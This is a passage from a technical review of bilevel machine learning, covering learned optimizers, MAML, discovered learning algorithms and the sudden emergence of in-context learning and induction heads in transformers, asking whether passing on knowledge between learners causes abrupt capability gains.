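Their second example has an error curve with two valleys. With low momentum (the tendency to keep moving in the previous direction), the optimizer settles in the first valley. With somewhat more, it rolls through into the second, deeper valley, and with still more, it swings between the two before settling in one of them. After a few steps, the final error changes smoothly with momentum. After many steps, the curve of final error against momentum has near-vertical cliffs, because a minute change in momentum decides which valley the run ends in. Real networks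 behave similarly. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam for 40 steps, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and keeping all random choices fixed. The runs started out alike but produced drastically different networks.

So a tiny change in h can abruptly change what an inner learner achieves, even though the learners pass nothing to each other. It is less clear how common these abrupt changes are. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) plots a learned optimizer's outer loss along a line through its settings and shows the same roughness, but the researchers picked that line from ten candidates to show the problem. Many random directions were flat and well behaved.

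One way to keep the derivatives small is to cut the run into short windows and differentiate through each separately, but the resulting derivatives can be wrong. In their 2018 experiments, Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate this way, starting close to the best value. Short windows pushed the rate down and made the results worse. A higher rate would have helped early in a run, and a slightly lower one later. The gradients summed over the short windows pointed away from the true gradient.

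Another remedy is to smooth out the cliffs by having the outer loop minimize the average of L over small random changes to h, rather than L(h) itself. *Evolution strategies* estimate the slope of this average without differentiating through the run. They nudge h at random many times, train an inner learner with each version, and move h towards the nudges that gave lower error. Metz and colleagues found that the variance of the derivative-based estimate started about five orders of magnitude lower than that of evolution strategies and became about twenty orders higher as outer training went on. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance. Evolution strategies work less well as h contains more numbers.

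Celo2 uses a later version, called persistent evolution strategies, which adjusts h after every 50 inner steps but keeps a running total of the nudges since the run began. Each adjustment therefore still takes into account how early nudges affect later results.

In *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) analyse a milder problem, in which the computed derivative may first move away from the true value as the run gets longer, before eventually approaching it. Leaving the earliest steps out of the calculation reduces the error and saves memory. A *warm start*, in which an inner run begins from where an earlier one ended, has a similar effect. This is inheritance by copied weights, but it helps by making the outer gradient more accurate, which should help the outer loop steadily.

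### From VeLO to optimizers trained in hours

VeLO remains the largest attempt to train a general-purpose optimizer. Its outer training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and ran for four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 accelerators. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this is about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO beat every hand-designed optimizer whose learning rate Metz and colleagues had tuned. It was more than four times as fast as Adam on about half of the tasks, and a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 settings of a strong Adam variant on over 85% of them.

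The advantage did not extend far beyond the training conditions. VeLO fell behind tuned optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion. It also got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. On one chemistry task, it was far ahead of the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse at 200,000 or more. In a simulated walking task that used reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), the robot learned only to stand still under one of the two training methods.

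VeLO's outer training used only networks that started from random weights. When Metz and colleagues applied VeLO to a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the error spiked immediately. Continuing VeLO's own runs also caused problems, although giving it the new total length often helped. An outer loop that uses only randomly initialized learners may therefore produce an update rule that works badly on learners with inherited knowledge, so adding inheritance later could easily cause a setback.

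In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on a standard suite of optimizer benchmarks. They found that it needs tuning for each problem after all, that it reduces training error no faster than competing optimizers, and that its final results are not necessarily better. These findings probably differ from the original results partly because of the choice of tasks and competing optimizers, but they leave little reason to see VeLO as a leap in capability.

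Research has since moved towards very small outer training runs. Learned optimizers are now usually compared with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that rebalances each update to give more weight to rarely used directions.

| Optimizer | Outer training | Training tasks | Largest language model tested | Against AdamW | Against Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | About 4,000 TPU-months | Wide range of generated tasks | 8 billion parameters, unstable | Worse than Celo2 and AdamW on large language models | Not compared |
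| Celo2 (February 2026) | 4.5 GPU-hours | Four sets of 8×8-pixel images | 1.3 billion | Better | Close to a tie at 124 million |
| ELO-Celo2 (July 2026) | Under 7 GPU-hours | The same four | 1.3 billion | Better | Better at 30 and 124 million, worse at 1.3 billion |
| Gradient-history optimizer (October 2026) | 0.87 GPU-hours | Four networks under 10,000 parameters | "Tiny" versions of BERT and GPT | Compared only with default Adam | Not compared |

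VeLO's outer training used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2's, though the chips differ. An earlier version of Celo had already reduced the total to 24 GPU-hours. The drop came from researchers' design changes rather than from the outer loop, although it looks abrupt on a chart of compute by year. For Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues left the step size for users to tune instead of learning it, rescaled every update to a standard size, and added Muon's rebalancing step. They also rescaled the networks at random during outer training so that four tasks would produce a wider range of gradients. Without this random rescaling, the validation loss of a 30-million-parameter language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42.

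Celo2 generalized well beyond its inner training runs, which lasted at most 2,000 steps. It trained an image model for 50,000 steps and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the time. It also kept up with AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO stalled. On a 124-million-parameter language model, however, it had little or no advantage over Muon. The best variant of Celo2 reached a final loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. That variant differs from Muon only in the update that enters the rebalancing step, so the learned part lowered the loss by only 0.0005 in this test, which could easily be noise. The default version of Celo2 did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.3679.

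*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes a learned optimizer that stores averages of past gradients over separate time spans and decides at each step how much weight each average gets. After only 64 outer updates, on runs of 160 steps, it trained a small BERT model for 100,000 steps, with Adam handling the input and output layers. The final loss was 3.463, compared with 3.810 when Adam trained every layer. On a small GPT model the losses were closer, at 4.250 and 4.268, and each step took 2.3 times as long. The rival optimizers ran on default settings, so these gains show how well it works without tuning, and it is still unclear whether it would beat a tuned AdamW or Muon.

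These comparisons use finished optimizers, so they give little evidence about whether progress during outer training was smooth. They mostly show that the optimizers' advantages shrink or disappear as model size or run length moves further from that of the training tasks.

### Passing on inner states in ELO

ELO is the most useful of these systems for the question of inheritance. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) observe that an outer loop that always restarts from random weights spends most of its effort on the early part of training, which it soon learns to handle, and too little on the late part, where small errors have accumulated and runs diverge.

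Their remedy is a *resume buffer*. After each run, the system stores the network's state from the step with the lowest error. The next run has an 80% chance of continuing from a stored state instead of starting afresh. When it does, the new inner learner starts with everything its predecessor had learned up to that step.

The buffer made things worse when used alone. The optimizer faced difficult late stages before it could handle easy early ones, and the outer gradients became large and noisy. Huang and colleagues therefore added an expert, either Adam or Muon. At first, the optimizer learned to imitate the expert's updates and the expert also steered the inner run, but the expert's influence then faded to zero. Imitation alone stabilized outer training and improved the results considerably. Adding the buffer to imitation improved them further, especially later in the test runs.

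In this experiment, as in Belew's simulation, inheritance helped only when the receiver could use what it got. Huang and colleagues report faster convergence and a lower outer loss at the same compute budget, which is an improvement in the rate of progress but not a sudden jump. The test is limited because the buffer holds one state by default and the outer loop optimizes the update rule. The networks' inherited knowledge therefore serves mainly as practice material and does not build up over many generations towards a separate goal. The gains were also uneven. With ELO, Celo2's accuracy on the ImageNet picture benchmark rose from 75.9% to 76.4% for one image model and from 75.8% to 76.1% for another.

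### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer that is itself a neural network, and can train neural networks, can in principle train its own successor. A better optimizer would then produce an even better one sooner. This is the self-reinforcing case of the accumulation model, in which knowledge speeds up further learning.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used one learned optimizer to train new ones. They first trained it on about 6,000 tasks, none of which involved training an optimizer. They then replaced Adam with it in the outer loop and trained new learned optimizers from random weights. Over 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers improved about as fast as they did under a tuned Adam. Performance got worse after 10,000 steps, which was also the length of the inner runs used to train the first optimizer.

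The experiment showed that a learned optimizer can train new learned optimizers, but not that repeating the process makes it faster. The learned optimizer was no better than Adam at this task, so a second round would have had no advantage over the first. Its successors also inherited none of its weights and benefited only from how well it trained them.

In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed Adam entirely. They created ten learned optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. Roughly every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and copied the winner, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, it also swapped in a different, randomly chosen trainer. The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster with half a million processor cores.

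For the first few days, the optimizers learned slowly or diverged because untrained optimizers were training them. They then matched Adam using a single fixed learning rate for all tasks. After that, outer training sped up, and they eventually outperformed Adam using a learning rate tuned for each task. Metz and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop.

Among learned optimizers, this result comes closest to the predicted jump. Progress is measured over outer-training time, which is the right axis, the score is an average over tasks, and learners did pass on knowledge by copying weights. But copying went on from the first day, and the acceleration began later. There is also no matching run without copying. The more direct explanation is that the trainers improved, and a population without copying might also have accelerated, though less reliably.

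It is also uncertain how long the feedback would have lasted. Part of the speed-up was recovery from a bad start, because a random optimizer is much worse at training than Adam. The 2020 result suggests that once a learned optimizer is about as good as Adam, replacing Adam with it barely changes the speed of outer training. The 2021 population outperformed tuned Adam, but on the kinds of task it had trained on, and the experiment ended there. VeLO's outer training later included other learned optimizers among its tasks.

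### MAML and its nearly idle inner loop

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, leaves the update rule alone and learns the starting weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). In a typical task, a network must tell five kinds of object apart after one picture of each. It starts from shared weights θ₀ and takes a few gradient steps. With a single step, this gives

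θ′ = θ₀ − α × (gradient of the task's error at θ₀)

The outer loop then changes θ₀ so that the adapted weights θ′ do well on new pictures from the same task. Because the inner run is short, we can differentiate through it, and the explosions described above mostly do not occur.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested whether MAML learns to learn quickly, as it appears to. They found that the inner steps substantially changed only the last layer, which assigns the labels. They then removed the inner loop for every other layer and called the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". On a standard test with five classes and one example of each, MAML and ANIL both got about 47% right. Accuracy was about the same when they dropped the last layer at test time and classified new pictures by comparing their internal features with those of the labelled examples.

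The outer loop had therefore done nearly all the learning in advance, by finding features that suit many tasks. The new tasks in these tests resemble the old ones, and a very different task might require more learning in the inner loop. Still, Pope's argument requires far more learning within lifetimes than in the outer loop, and this result is the reverse. In MAML, learners gain little worth saving during their lifetimes, and the outer loop can store what it finds directly in every learner's starting weights. Passing one learner's adapted last layer to the next would achieve little, especially because the labels change from task to task.

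### Discovered learning algorithms

The outer loop can also search for entire learning algorithms. *AutoML-Zero*, by Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), starts from empty programs. Each program has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from examples, and evolution fills these parts with basic mathematical operations. The search repeatedly picks the best of a small random sample of programs, copies it with a random change and discards the oldest program in the population. The tasks are simple, such as telling apart two classes of small pictures.

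The search found a linear model and later found improvements such as normalized gradients and averaged weights. It also rediscovered small neural networks with gradient descent. In the run that Real and colleagues plotted, accuracy rose when a useful component appeared and then stayed almost flat until the next one. The plot shows the number of algorithms evaluated on a logarithmic scale, so the later plateaus lasted much longer than they appear to.

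A child program inherits its parent's code, but its memory starts empty, so it keeps nothing the parent learned from the pictures. These steps therefore happened without inner learners passing on what they had learned. They resemble the hypothetical world in which a valuable string of bits is useless until somebody finds it. When the outer loop searches among discrete parts that help only when complete, gains will tend to be sudden regardless of what the learners can pass on.

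Neural networks offer a more gradual way to represent an algorithm. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether an outer loop could find alternatives to basic reinforcement learning concepts such as the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented a much larger version called DiscoRL, which also appeared in *Nature*.

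In DiscoRL, each agent outputs a choice of actions and some extra predictions with no fixed meaning. A separate *meta-network* takes these outputs and the agent's rewards and determines what the agent should learn from them. This meta-network serves as the learning rule, and it starts out random. Many agents learn in parallel with the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well they do and adjusts the meta-network by differentiating through their learning. Over time, the extra predictions came to carry useful information, for example about large rewards in the near future.

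The first version, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games, and Oh and colleagues then tested it on two other collections of environments. They added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks. Performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. Measuring how performance scales with the training tasks requires a separate round of discovery for each set of tasks. The result concerns task generalization, because the agents share a learning rule but do not pass on what they have learned about their own games.

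Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared different outer loops on the same kinds of learned algorithm. Some outer loops adjusted a neural network by evolution strategies or gradients. Others distilled such a network into a second network or a readable formula, or asked a language model to propose new algorithms as code. Readable formulas worked poorly for algorithms with a memory or many inputs. Distillation into a second network, which passes knowledge from one learned algorithm to another, sometimes improved performance without further experience in the environments. Goldie and colleagues recommend it as a way to improve performance that takes few extra resources.

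The language model needed the fewest trials. It was given the scores of earlier proposals before making the next. Such searches typically test tens of algorithms, whereas the evolutionary search that produced Lion, a readable optimizer, evaluated 30,000 candidates for a single random seed. But the language model was effective only when it had a good existing algorithm to start from. Its training had also given it a great deal of human knowledge, so its efficiency cannot be attributed to the record of earlier trials alone.

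## Networks trained to learn from examples in their input

A learned optimizer improves another network by changing its weights, whereas a meta-trained network improves its own predictions as it processes more examples in its input. It stores what it learns about the task only in its activations, which are lost when the sequence ends. The ability to learn from examples in this way often appears suddenly during training, although what one inner learner learns is not passed to the next.

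### Scoring every step of a lifetime

Kirsch and colleagues train their transformer to minimize

J(h) = average over tasks of Σⱼ loss( f(first j − 1 examples, xⱼ; h), yⱼ )

h stands for the transformer's weights, which the outer loop trains. The jth picture of a task is xⱼ, its label is yⱼ, and f is the network's prediction of that label after reading the previous j − 1 labelled pictures. The sum has one term for each picture in a 100-picture dataset, so the first term is the score for a guess made with no labelled examples, and the last is the score for a prediction made after 99.

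When the labels mean something different in every task, the later terms in this formula can fall only if the network uses the examples it has read. Gradient descent on h therefore favours weights that turn examples into better predictions. Such weights contain a learning algorithm, even though the formula does not refer to learning.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) had earlier done the same for reinforcement learning in *RL²*. Their agent is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. Its inputs are its observations, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode. A *trial* consists of several episodes in one randomly drawn environment. The hidden state carries over between episodes but not between trials, so a trial is one lifetime.

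The outer loop maximizes the total reward over the whole trial. In a new maze, spending the first episode searching can increase this total if it makes the later episodes faster. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the need to explore is only implicit in this objective. DeepMind later developed the approach on a much larger scale with its Adaptive Agent (AdA).

Duan and colleagues tested the method on slot machines with unknown odds. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the agent won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the agent won 438.9 times and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate that method's choices, so it could represent a better algorithm than the one the outer loop had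 found.

### From memorizing tasks to learning new ones

Meta-training needs thousands of tasks, and Kirsch and colleagues make them all from one set of pictures. Each task uses its own random matrix to scramble the pixels of every picture in the same way. It also randomly permutes the labels, so every handwritten 3 might be labeled 7. Pictures of the same digit still resemble each other after scrambling, but the network can't infer their label until its input includes a labeled example of that digit.

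An ordinary classifier that sees one picture at a time can store a limited number of these tasks, and that number grows in proportion to its size. The transformer can handle a seemingly unlimited number once it is large enough and trained on enough tasks, presumably because it has stopped storing individual tasks.

With few training tasks, the transformer memorizes them all and labels the first picture of a sequence as accurately as the last. With more tasks, it uses the first examples in a sequence to identify which memorized task they come from. Its accuracy then rises within a sequence, but only on tasks from training. Past the threshold of about 8,192 tasks, its accuracy also rises within sequences from unseen tasks.

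Near that boundary, whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on chance. Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer from 32 random starting points for each number of tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, almost every run either memorized or generalized. With more tasks, every run generalized. The change was much smoother on pictures of clothing than on handwritten digits, so its sharpness depends partly on the data.

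The resulting learner works, but its accuracy is modest. After 99 examples of handwritten digits, it labels the next one correctly 73.7% of the time. Gradient descent with tuned settings reaches 70.3% after one pass through the same examples, and MAML reaches 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the transformer reaches only 19.4%.

Memory size matters more than the number of weights. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, reached only 25.4% on the digits. It must store everything it has learned in a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access every earlier position in every layer. When Kirsch and colleagues varied memory size in several architectures, those with equal memory performed about equally well, even though their numbers of weights differed greatly. This makes sense in a bilevel setup, because the memory has to hold everything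 the inner learner learns during its lifetime.

### A long plateau and three ways to shorten it

The comparisons above are between finished runs, but Kirsch and colleagues also followed the loss within a run on 65,536 tasks. It stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the network memorized slight regularities in its training tasks, and its loss on unseen tasks rose before it learned to generalize to them. Stopping the run at step 30,000 would have suggested that the network couldn't learn to learn.

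Larger batches shorten the plateau, measured in training steps. Each step averages over more tasks, which makes the gradient less noisy, and the number of steps on the plateau falls as a power of the batch size. But the network trains on more tasks in total before the drop, so larger batches save time only if the hardware can process the extra tasks in parallel.

Reducing a small constant in the Adam optimizer also shortens the plateau, by more than half. Adam normally scales up tiny gradients like those on the plateau, but this constant, which keeps its formula numerically stable, limits the scaling.

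The most informative remedy is to use one fixed order of labels in part of each batch. The network can easily memorize this part, and it then moves smoothly to general learning with no plateau. It gains the same kind of ability without a jump, so in this system the abruptness comes from the mix of training tasks and is not an unavoidable feature of learning to learn. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that many natural kinds of data, including language, contain easy parts that help in the same way.

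### Why the drop is abrupt

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, explain both the plateau and the split between runs with a much simpler task. Each item in a fixed random set has a label of +1 or −1. The network reads 100 labelled items, then an unlabelled copy of one of them. It can predict the copy's label from memory, or find the matching item in its input and copy the label from there. A one-layer transformer shows all the behaviour of interest, including a sharp change from memorizing to copying when the set contains about 10,000 items.

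They then reduce this network to two parts whose outputs add up. One memorizes labels. The other uses attention, and two numbers describe it. The first, β, measures how strongly attention prefers the matching item. The second, w, measures how much the answer depends on the label that attention picks up. In a context of N items, the matching one gets weight e^β and each of the others gets weight 1, so its share of the attention is e^β/(e^β + N − 1). Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

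dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N)we^β

where c is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1.

These equations make β and w depend on each other. Focusing on the right item is useless if the answer ignores its label, and using the labels is nearly useless if attention is spread over all 100 items. Since both numbers start near zero, neither can grow quickly. If we leave out the small c₂ term, hold c at one half and start both numbers at zero, the equations have an exact solution. For N = 100 it gives

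| Share of the waiting time elapsed | β | w | Attention on the matching item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1.35 | 1.64 | 3.8% |
| 99% | 3.32 | 2.58 | 22% |

After nine-tenths of the wait, the network has almost nothing to show for it. The rest comes in a rush, although the same smooth equations hold throughout and nothing new happens at the moment of the jump. (They stop being accurate soon after the last row, because they assume that e^β is well below N.)

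The whole wait lasts about 2.5N × e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. Because β₀ is in the exponent, small random differences in β₀ lead to large differences in when a run jumps.

As the memorizing part of the network improves, c falls and both numbers grow more slowly. If memorization is complete before attention has developed, c reaches zero and the network never learns to use its input. Memorization and copying reduce the same errors, so the outcome depends on which is learned first. The time needed to memorize grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, while the time needed to learn copying does not depend on the number of items, so memorization finishes first only when there are few items. Near the threshold, the random initialization determines which is learned first, which explains why runs fall into two groups.

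Nguyen and Reddy tested two predictions of this account. The first was that the threshold grows as context length to the power 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer. The second was that the network needs a small statistical bias to leave the plateau. In a random context, the matching item's label is slightly more likely to be the majority label, which pushes w upwards. When they removed this bias by giving every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, far more runs failed to learn.

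Other small transformers show similar progress during a plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one to add each number in a list to the number before it. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150 and later dropped suddenly, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose steadily during the plateau. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing it lengthened the plateau. This sudden drop differs from the scoring effects Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described, because loss is a continuous measure.

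A network on a plateau has often learned part of the solution. Gopalani and Hu's network, for example, quickly learned to copy the first number, which needs no addition. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for such plateaus in models that predict a token from the few tokens before it. The gradient nearly vanishes at solutions that use fewer of those tokens, so training slows there.

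### Induction heads in language models

A language model can be trained to learn from its input without separate tasks. Training scores the model's prediction of each token in a text from all the tokens before it, and the model can predict better by picking up the names, phrases and patterns of that particular text.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how this ability develops in 34 transformers. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as high a probability, on a geometric average. In large models, the rise came within the first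 1 or 2% of training. It also appeared as a bump in the overall loss curve.

*Induction heads* formed in the same window. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it predicts "sat". This requires two heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it, and the second searches these records for the current token. Like β and w, each is of little use without the other.

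This simple rule can also mislead the models. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

One-layer transformers cannot normally form induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved sharply. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, from as few as 15 snapshots of training.

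Later evidence has weakened the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, which carry a compact summary of the task, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Removing function vector heads seriously harmed performance. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function vector heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

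Much of the disagreement comes from how learning from examples is measured. When the measure compared the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training, and found none that changed in the other direction. The jump reported in 2022 is therefore real, but it shows models gaining a simpler ability, which probably helps them develop the ability to learn tasks from examples.

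It is also a jump that people can predict. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) fitted a formula for the number of training updates before induction heads appear:

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, induction heads should appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%, the same trade-off that Kirsch and colleagues found. The predicted and observed points at which induction heads appeared had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

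The data must also contain enough repetition. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on synthetic text, induction heads did not form if pairs of tokens recurred too rarely or too unreliably. With natural text, the heads did not form if the context was 16 tokens or shorter.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that induction developed gradually in models with about a billion parameters trained on a dataset called DCLM. The tendency to direct spare attention to the first token instead appeared abruptly, and the two changes were separated by a factor of 10 to 20 in training tokens. Each model had only ten checkpoints, so the data show only the rough shape of each change.

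### Abrupt gains without inheritance

Nothing passes between lifetimes in these systems, so r in the accumulation model is zero and the jump is in L, the amount a learner can gain on its own. A bilevel system can therefore improve abruptly without inheritance, and a sudden gain alone does not show that its learners have begun to pass on knowledge.

The weights persist from one sequence to the next and carry some knowledge of earlier tasks, but they do so from the first step of training, so the start of this carryover can't explain a drop at step 35,000. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, moreover, the more the weights store about particular items, the more slowly the model learns to use its input.

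In these networks, the ability to learn within a lifetime appears suddenly, which challenges Pope's picture of inner learners that improve steadily. The experiments don't test Pope's claim that the start of inheritance produces a jump.

Copying trained weights into a new network can remove a jump. Gopalani and Hu took the attention and embedding weights from a finished run, froze them in a new network and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The new network learned much faster and had no significant plateau. Copying the finished feed-forward layers instead left the plateau in place, so removing it depended on copying the part that was slow to learn.

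*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes copying within a single model. The 3-billion-parameter model started with four layers and grew by duplicating them. The final model's twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original layers. In both cases, the copying is between or within the outer loop's weights rather than between inner lifetimes, so these are only analogies to culture. Still, they show that a network can be given a component it would otherwise have to learn.

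### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a similar threshold in a problem where the best possible answers are known. Each task has a hidden vector v of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x with an output y, and has to predict the output for a new input. Each output is the dot product v·x plus noise.

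If only the training tasks could ever occur, the best method would be to compare the examples with every stored vector and average the vectors, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If any vector could occur, with its numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, the best estimate would be ridge regression:

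v̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs seen so far, y now stands for all their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression needs no list of tasks, so it works just as well on new ones.

The method that relies on the list always has a lower training loss than ridge regression, however long the list is. Yet further training on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to ridge regression when the number of tasks was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to the list method when it was below. Stronger weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) lowered the threshold. Adding layers or widening the network raised it, so networks with more room to memorize needed more tasks before they generalized.

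This could mean that networks generalize when they run out of capacity to memorize tasks, or that memorizing many tasks takes too long. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for both. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. A fixed list of rule sets determined which symbol tends to follow another. When the list had more than about 94 sets, the transformers suddenly formed an induction head and could predict sequences that followed new rules.

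The relative speed of generalizing and memorizing determines this first threshold. Slowing only the generalizing part of the network, without changing its architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which rules each sequence followed sped up memorizing and raised the threshold tenfold.

A second threshold, at about 7,000 sets of rules, appears to depend on the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes first and memorizes the sets later. Above the second, it should never memorize them, however long it trains. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how the delay before memorizing lengthens as the number of sets grows.

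| Experiment | What the network could memorize | Number above which it generalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled picture sets | About 8,192 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labels of random items | About 10,000 |
| Raventós and colleagues | Vectors of eight numbers | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Rules for sequences of symbols | About 94 at first, about 7,000 for good |

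So no single number of tasks is enough in general, and the range the tasks cover also matters. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how wide a range of directions the task vectors covered. A transformer trained on many tasks from a narrow range could solve new tasks from that range but not from outside it. It began to generalize beyond the training range when the training tasks covered an angle of about 120 degrees, and adding dimensions or layers did not change this threshold.

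### How the ability can fade

A network that has learned to learn from its input may lose the ability if training continues. Nguyen and Reddy's model shows one way this can happen. Once the network can copy labels from its input, it makes few errors, so memorization continues, but extremely slowly. Weight decay keeps pushing w towards zero. At first the remaining errors are enough to counteract the decay, but as the memorized labels take over, this effect weakens and w shrinks. In their experiments, the ability faded when weight decay was stronger on the attention part than on the memorizing part. Their theory predicts no fading without weight decay on w.

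Gibson and colleagues regard fading as a form of overfitting, since the network eventually fits its own list of tasks and does worse on new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead calls it an effect of underfitting. On this account, the general solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one, so a network passes through it on the way to memorizing. Both accounts agree that when the list of tasks is finite and the network can store it, memorizing gives the lowest training loss, and general learning is a stage on the way to memorizing.

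Training on more tasks makes this stage last longer or prevents memorization from taking over. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss fell steadily with either 10 or 100 training tasks, but loss on new tasks rose with 10 and fell throughout with 100.

A network can lose this ability much more gradually than it gained it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a network first labelled pictures using the examples in its input. It then moved to a mixed strategy, in which it still took the available labels from the input but used its weights to match them to pictures. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences while the balance slowly shifted. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews another explanation for this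 loss, in which learning from the input is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough of them for its weights to do better.

A network's reliance on examples in its input usually fades during training as it comes to rely on its weights, but some tasks reverse this order. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found the usual fading when a transformer classified handwritten characters under stable conditions. When it predicted values of a sine wave, the network relied on its weights first and relied more on the examples only later in training, especially when those examples were highly reliable.

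## Population-based training and the copying of weights

Unlike meta-trained transformers, networks in population-based training (PBT) pass on everything they have learned, because weak networks copy all the weights of strong ones. If inheritance alone were enough to cause sudden capability gains in a bilevel setup, those gains should be easy to see in PBT.

### How the algorithm works

Jaderberg and colleagues call the networks in a population workers. Each worker starts with its own random weights and its own settings. A *step* updates its weights once under its current settings, and *eval* measures its score. A worker is *ready* once it has trained for long enough since its last change, which took 2,000 steps for translation and 1 to 10 million steps in the game for game-playing agents.

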